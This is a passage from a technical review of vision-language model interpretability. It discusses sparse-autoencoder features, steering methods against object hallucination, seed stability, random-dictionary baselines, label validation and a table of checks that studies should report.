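The comparison favors the encoder, though. The researchers used the known positions of the marked points and compared the encoder's vectors there directly. The VLM had to find the points, read their letters, work out the task and make the comparison itself. Most of the tasks also involve several images, but the VLMs were trained on LLaVA-1.5's data, which mostly pairs text with a single image. Part of the gap may therefore reflect an unfamiliar task. But InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, which were trained more extensively, showed a similar gap.

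Fu and colleagues tested whether the prompt was the problem by training up to ten extra input vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, but accuracy rose only slightly. Fine-tuning the language model helped more on most tasks than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. They report on the project page for *Hidden in plain sight* that fine-tuning the language model also improved attention to the images the most. This supports the view that the language model is the bottleneck, although it is much larger than the other two parts and so has more capacity to learn a new task.

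### Features linked to hallucination

If the cause of an error is visible inside the model, researchers should be able to predict the error and perhaps prevent it. Damianos and colleagues, who had used transcoders to trace caption words back to image patches, also compared Gemma 3's attribution graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers. They used GPT-5 to label the answers.

The graphs for correct and hallucinated answers differed only slightly. Paths spanned an average of 69.6 token positions for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinated ones. The strongest feature accounted for 5.0% of total activation in correct answers and 5.3% in hallucinated ones. A classifier that used five such measures reached an AUC of 0.68. Random guessing scored 0.55 on the same data instead of the expected 0.50, which shows how noisy a sample of 150 is.

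Shorter paths would be consistent with answers that depend less on the image, because the visual tokens come before the text. But a shorter question or answer could also shorten the paths. The measures describe the graph's shape, not its content, so they can't show whether a visual feature was missing or unused.

Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, looked for individual features that separate correct from wrong answers. They asked LLaVA-1.6 10,000 questions about whether an object was in a photo. Half the objects were present, and the others were absent but likely to appear in such a scene. For each SAE feature, they calculated a separation score:

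separation score = share of correct answers with the feature active − share of wrong answers with the feature active

They called the highest-scoring feature the "visual understanding feature" and the lowest-scoring one the "hallucinated feature". The first feature's activation separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.93, and the second's did so with an AUC of 0.82.

Without steering, 31.2% of LLaVA-1.6's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photo. Adding the visual understanding direction lowered this to 21.4%, and adding the hallucinated direction raised it to 38.0%. Random features had almost no effect (31.0%).

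It is less clear whether the feature represents visual understanding. Steering with the three highest-scoring features together gave 30.2%, hardly better than no steering, so a high separation score doesn't reliably identify useful features. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions rose by less than half a point on each of the three sets. The feature may mostly make the model mention fewer objects in its captions. The main results don't include how many real objects the captions still named, which would help test this.

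Some evidence suggests that steering does more than change how cautious the model is. On POPE, steering a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, corrected similar numbers of wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers (37 and 41). Steering also increased the model's attention to the image in the last eight layers.

Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, studied the image encoder instead. Ten features in their SAE for LLaVA-1.5 were among the 20 strongest for every image, and they called the other strong features image-specific. Setting the image-specific features to zero lowered POPE accuracy from 84.6% to 63.1%, while doing the same to the ten that were always strong changed almost nothing.

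Lyu and colleagues conclude that disrupted image-specific features are the main cause of hallucination. Their experiment shows that the model needs these features, but not that ordinary errors occur because they are missing. Two individual cases are more informative, because in both the encoder had represented something false. LLaVA called a black apple red while a feature for strawberries was strongly active, and suppressing that feature corrected the answer. In a photo of sheep, suppressing a weaker dog feature stopped the model from reporting a dog.

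Their correction method, contrastive neuron steering, compares the feature activations z for the original image with the activations z′ for a noisy copy:

z̃ = z + λ(z − z′)

Features that noise weakens become stronger, and features that noise creates become weaker. The ten constant features do not change. The table compares the benchmark changes with those from SAVE. The POPE column uses the version of the test in which the absent objects are chosen at random.

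| Method | Model | Captions with invented objects (%) | POPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVE | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2 → 21.4 | 92.2 → 92.6 |
| SAVE | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2 → 28.0 | 92.7 → 92.8 |
| SAVE | Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0 → 20.2 | 90.9 → 92.7 |
| Contrastive steering | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.1 → 51.2 | 84.6 → 87.8 |
| Contrastive steering | Qwen-VL | 52.1 → 48.7 | 85.2 → 88.2 |
| Contrastive steering | LLaVA-NeXT | 30.2 → 29.2 | 84.2 → 87.2 |

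SAVE mainly improved captions, while contrastive steering brought larger gains on direct questions. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, contrastive steering also raised the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned from 51.0% to 52.4%, so the model didn't improve its captions just by leaving things out.

It is unclear how much the SAE contributes to these gains. Because its decoder is linear, the method adds the difference between two reconstructed vectors, except that it leaves out the ten constant features. Adding the difference between the encoder's original vectors might work about as well. With the constant features left in, LLaVA-1.5's captions still improved by 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 points without them.

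### Do text-like directions hide the image?

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training can push visual tokens toward directions that are common in text, and that these directions then obscure visual details.

To find the directions, they collected token vectors from captions and calculated their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The leading components were nearly the same for different caption collections. They then removed the leading components k₁, k₂ and so on from each visual token v, where m is the average text vector:

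v ← v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ)kᵢ

In selected examples, the logit lens decoded patches as words such as "a" and "in" before the removal and as "doorway" and "man" after it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, while the share of real objects mentioned stayed at about 67%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%. POPE scores rose by about one point for both models.

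Removing these directions during training also helped. When the researchers trained only the projector and removed the top two components from its output, LLaVA scored 63.8 on captioning images that contain text, compared with 60.3 with the same training but no removal.

These results show that the directions can interfere with answers, but not that they represent expectations from language. Saini and colleagues' strongest argument for hidden visual detail is that linear probes for 80 kinds of object worked better after the removal. Yet removing directions can't add information. Write P for the removal, ignoring constant offsets. A probe with weights w that works on Pv gives the same result as a probe with weights Pw on the original vector:

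w · (Pv) = (Pw) · v

The better probe was therefore already possible on the original tokens, but training didn't find it. Large variation along a few directions can make a probe harder to train, whatever those directions represent. NeuronEye also improved slightly when it weakened the two directions along which visual tokens vary most, which it chose without using text. Removing equally strong directions unrelated to text would test the language explanation.

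VISTA trains visual tokens to fit text features. It lowered scores on POPE, a hallucination benchmark, in some models and raised them in others. If resemblance to text caused hallucination in general, VISTA should have increased hallucination across models.

The model's responses to photos of dining tables without people, cups or bottles are a more direct sign of language expectations. The original model often mentioned the missing objects, and removing the text directions cut the rate by more than half on average. But these objects also appear with dining tables in photos, so the encoder could have learned the association from images.

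### Can the model use what a probe can read?

The main objection to the claim that VLMs ignore visual evidence is that a probe may read information in a form the model can't use. Suppose the image tokens for a white fence represent "white" along a direction u, but no attention head copies u to the text positions. A probe trained on these tokens would easily find u, but the model couldn't use it to answer a question about the fence's color.

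Fu and colleagues' tests are open to this objection because the researchers supplied the comparison between vectors. VELens is less open to it because it uses the model's own output matrix, and its classifier receives only one number per layer. But when the model answers, it applies that matrix only at the last position, so it first has to move the information there from the visual tokens.

Interventions give better evidence. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from every text token to the visual tokens inside the object's box by adding 2 to the attention scores in all layers. This multiplies the weights by about 7.4 before they are rescaled to sum to 1. The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

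The difference between 25.2% and 12% supports the diagnosis, since the intervention didn't give the model the color. But the box did give it the location. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) avoided this by using the model's own deep-layer attention to choose which regions to highlight. This consistently improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training, so these models had already located useful evidence that they weren't fully using.

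There is similar evidence for spatial questions. Adding the directions found by position classifiers to visual tokens improved the model's answers, so the model could use position information in that form but normally gave it too little weight.

For most errors, the evidence still comes only from probes. If the 25.2% figure applies to LLaVA, the attention intervention corrected only about a fifth of all LLaVA's errors by using visual evidence that VELens had detected. In the remaining errors, the visual evidence could be in a form the model can't use, or the intervention may have been too crude to help.

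SAE features could help show whether a wrong answer comes from a missing visual feature or an unused one. In photos where the model correctly calls a fence white, researchers could remove the "white" feature from the fence's tokens and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the model's answer depends on that feature. They could then measure the same feature in photos of white fences that the model calls brown. Normal activation would suggest that the model didn't use the feature, while weak activation would suggest that the error arose before the layer the SAE was trained on.

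## How far can sparse autoencoder features be trusted as evidence?

If researchers remove a "white" feature from the visual tokens of a fence and the model stops calling the fence white, the effect is real, but how to interpret it depends on the SAE. Another training run might not have produced that feature. A dictionary of random directions might have contained one that works just as well. The label "white" might fit the examples that activate the feature most strongly but few others. The model's own neurons might have provided the same information without an SAE. Researchers have investigated all four possibilities, though mostly in language models and image encoders rather than on visual tokens.

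### Do different training runs find the same features?

An SAE's initial weights are random numbers that depend on a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the features of one SAE one to one with those of another to maximize the total cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

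Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had 32,768 features each and shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it would fire, but the most similar feature in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful.

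The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Venhoff and colleagues used this collection to read visual tokens. If a Gemma Scope feature seems to persist from layer to layer, part of the similarity may come from the shared seed.

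The best reply is that the unstable features matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Similarly, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that retraining a sparse autoencoder on SigLIP2 reproduced the most active features but few of the rare ones.

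Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features reflect low-dimensional spaces that do recur between runs. For example, one SAE might describe a four-dimensional space with the four coordinate axes, and another with (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the same space, but none of their features would count as shared, because every feature in one set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 to every feature in the other.

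Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran a stricter test on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature at one layer and measured the change δ in the encoder's output. Li then removed the feature's match in an SAE with another seed and measured the change δ′:

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The removal carries over if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first change. Each setting had five SAEs and 2,560 pairs of features.

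| Encoder and layer (of 12) | Features per SAE | Pairs that carried over | Features that carried over to all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | – |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. Passing is therefore good evidence that two runs found the same thing. Similar directions alone are weaker evidence. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had similarities above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions, but 208 of them failed. Two features can have similar directions and still fire on different patches or with different strength.

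The last two rows differ only in dictionary size, and the smaller dictionary did much better, as results from language models would suggest. Li used the third row's setting to develop the test, so that comparison is less clean. The low result at layer 6 may be due more to density than depth, because an average of 552 features were active per token there, compared with 76 in the last row.

Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. At layer 6, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345. This result doesn't rule out shared spaces, because fixed weights can't reproduce a rotated set of features that switch on for different patches. A better test would be to remove a whole group of features in each SAE and compare the effects.

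Seed dependence most weakens claims that treat the dictionary as a complete list. Another training run with a different seed could change the share of multimodal features in LLaVA-NeXT or produce the "six" feature missing from Gemma 3's graph. Intervention results are more robust, because removing a given direction has the same effect on the model however researchers found it. But researchers can't conclude from one run that this direction is the model's own unit for "white".

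### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values and trained only the rest. The second also trained the decoder directions, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The third kept its encoder directions fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature.

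The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 features, 160 of them active per token. The concept test uses the single feature that best separates examples of a concept from other text, where chance is 0.50. The editing test checks whether an edit can change one fact without changing related ones, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.

| Test | Fully trained | Decoder nearly fixed | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
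|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions fitted the features of the nearly fixed version almost as well as those of the trained one (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

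However, training can still move the nearly fixed version's directions toward real features of the model. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so the result can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with a completely fixed decoder is the fairer baseline, and the trained SAE clearly outperforms it at reconstruction and editing.

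Trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and SAE types. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. In two of the three model layers tested, however, all versions had editing scores between 0.48 and 0.54, so the editing test hardly distinguished them there.

The concept test is the most worrying for VLM research. It picks the best of tens of thousands of features, and in a dictionary that large some random directions will fit by luck. Park and colleagues found their "visual understanding feature" in LLaVA through a similar search. Their control used features selected at random from the same trained SAE, without a search. A stricter control would repeat the whole search in a dictionary of random directions.

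Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, and each explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features. The other three recovered 7–9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. An SAE trained on everyday photos could reconstruct visual tokens well and still lack features for rare objects.

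The study covers vision only in an appendix, where the researchers compared the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had released for CLIP with untrained SAEs by looking at the photos that activated rare features. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the untrained ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers did not score the features, so the comparison neither confirms nor rules out the problem for images. One reason to expect the problem is that frozen decoders had already reproduced most of the gain in the monosemanticity score for location encoders.

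### Do labels hold beyond the best examples?

A feature's label usually comes from the images that activate it most strongly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared every activation above zero with human annotations. They trained SAEs on the summary vectors of CLIP and DINOv2, using photos of birds with 312 annotated attributes and everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they looked for a set of up to three features in which at least one was active when the attribute was present and none was active when it was absent.

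A feature can match an attribute by accident, for instance because it responds to the usual background. To check for this, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of images that differed in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, with changes such as a spotted breast instead of a plain one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object had disappeared. The score rises when the matching features switch on for an added attribute and off for a removed one:

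score = average change for added attributes − average change for removed attributes

This score fell to almost zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, while the average monosemanticity score barely changed. At least by the first score, then, trained SAEs on image encoders find something that untrained ones don't. But every weight in the untrained SAE was random, which makes it an easier baseline to beat than one where only the decoder is random.

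The examples also show how a label can be slightly wrong. The top four images for a feature that matched "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball. Features that matched orange upperparts on birds also fired for orange underparts. For purple underparts, a rare attribute, none of the top four images was correct. All the SAEs matched the annotations much less well than classifiers trained directly on the encoder's vectors, so some information in those vectors had no clear feature of its own.

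For CLIP on everyday scenes, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but beyond about 1,000 features most types of SAE responded less reliably to the edited images. The decline was milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their largest dictionary had only 4,096 features. VLM studies often use at least ten times as many. They also tend to train on more varied images, so the best size for them could be larger.

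*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested feature descriptions that were not chosen from a fixed list of concepts. The researchers divided each photo into a 4 × 4 grid and had LLaVA-1.5 describe every cell. A language model received the cell descriptions for five photos, along with a feature's activations, and named the feature's concept. It then used this name to predict the feature's activations on five other strongly activating photos and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

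Scores averaged 0.28 to 0.43 for the sparsest type of SAE and 0.02 to 0.16 for TopK SAEs. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions in one setting, the score dropped from 0.35 to −0.01, so the method depends on image content. In a survey of 16 people covering two features, the language model's scores for individual images correlated with people's scores at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

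Across 27 combinations of encoder, dataset and SAE type, this new score did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or with standard measures such as reconstruction. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to show that features are interpretable.

That conclusion is reasonable, but their comparison probably exaggerates the disagreement. It mixes datasets with different levels of similarity among their images, which shifts the baseline of the monosemanticity score. On average, about half of all features were active in the plain ReLU SAEs and about 20% in the TopK SAEs, far more than in most VLM studies. A low score can also result from a poor description of a grid cell rather than a confusing feature.

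### How often would three labels match by chance?

The matching rate, which Venhoff and colleagues and Kravets and colleagues used for text features at visual tokens, has a similar problem. The judge model sees three labels per image, and one match is enough. If an unrelated label has a probability p of fitting an image, and the three labels are independent, then:

chance rate = 1 − (1 − p)³

Even with p = 0.1, the chance rate is 27%. Broad labels such as "people" or "outdoor activities" raise p because they fit many photos, and a lenient judge raises it further. Discarding features that fire on many images helps only partly, because a feature can fire rarely and still have a broad label.

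Chance alone probably doesn't explain the best results. To reach the 0.63 that Kravets and colleagues measured for DINOv2 with their constraint, unrelated labels would each have to fit 28% of the images. Researchers could measure the actual chance level by showing the judge each image with the three labels selected for a different image, while keeping the judge, instructions and layer the same. If the same few broad labels come up for most images, the rate will hardly fall.

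The result can then be corrected:

corrected rate = (matching rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

After correcting for chance, a matching rate of 0.63 with a chance rate of 0.27 becomes 0.49. Researchers would need to measure the chance rate at every layer, because each layer has its own SAE and its own labels. If the labels in later layers are broader, part of the steep rise in the matching rate around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B could come from a higher chance rate instead of a better match between images and text.

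### Are neurons enough?

Neurons avoid some of these problems. Because they are part of the model, they don't depend on the random seed used to train a separate dictionary, and they leave no reconstruction error. Cammarata disputes the old objection that neurons have too many meanings. According to IBTimes UK, the preliminary audit found that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

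Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the interpretability figures of 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of neurons in one model, and the second is a share of poles in another. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main meaning in only 81% of neurons, and those two meanings may still differ.

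Hindustan Times reports Neel Nanda's concern that knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding of it, since neurons can have a different role in combination with others. SAE features have the same limitation.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once. This partly answers the concern about completeness, because it covers what neurons do and not just what activates them. Together, the two studies give good reason to try neurons first when studying what an MLP computes. In VLMs, neurons would then be an alternative to transcoders, and attribution graphs built from neurons wouldn't need error nodes for the MLPs.

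However, this evidence comes from language models processing text and from image classifiers such as Inception v1, so it doesn't apply directly to visual tokens. In a VLM's language model, a neuron with one clear meaning for text could respond to something else at image positions. The closest evidence comes from LLaVA-NeXT, where human raters found SAE features only slightly easier to interpret than neurons.

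A more basic obstacle is that a visual token already contains information from the image encoder when it enters the language model. Krojer and colleagues found that in VLMs with frozen language models, the token often changes little up to the middle layers, so most of its vector didn't come from the language model's neurons. A complete list of active neurons would describe what the language model adds to the token, but not what came from the image encoder. Describing the whole token still requires an SAE or another method, such as LatentLens.

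### Checks to expect from a study

Which checks a study needs depends on what it claims.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The feature belongs to the model, not to one training run | Match it with features from other seeds and compare the effects of removing them |
| Training found meaningful features | Repeat the measurements, including any search for the best feature, with untrained and partly frozen SAEs of the same size and sparsity |
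| The label describes the feature | Test it on weak activations and random images, and on pairs of images that differ only in the labeled property |
| The labels match the image | Show the judge labels from other images, separately for each layer |
| The model uses the feature | Remove it where it is naturally active, and compare this with removing random directions that change the tokens by the same amount |
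| The SAE is worth using | Compare it with neurons and with steering vectors that don't need an SAE |

Most of these checks need only modest compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100 processor, so three partly frozen versions would add about a day and a half. They recommend using several seeds where possible and reporting the gap on each measure separately, because a trained SAE can be clearly better at reconstruction but only slightly better at detecting concepts.

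Li found that comparing what two features add at the edited layer predicts whether a removal will carry over from one seed to another. The prediction was wrong for only 1–2% of pairs. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the comparison took about 0.01 seconds per pair, while the full test took about one second. Researchers could screen a whole dictionary this way and save the full test for the features their conclusions depend on.
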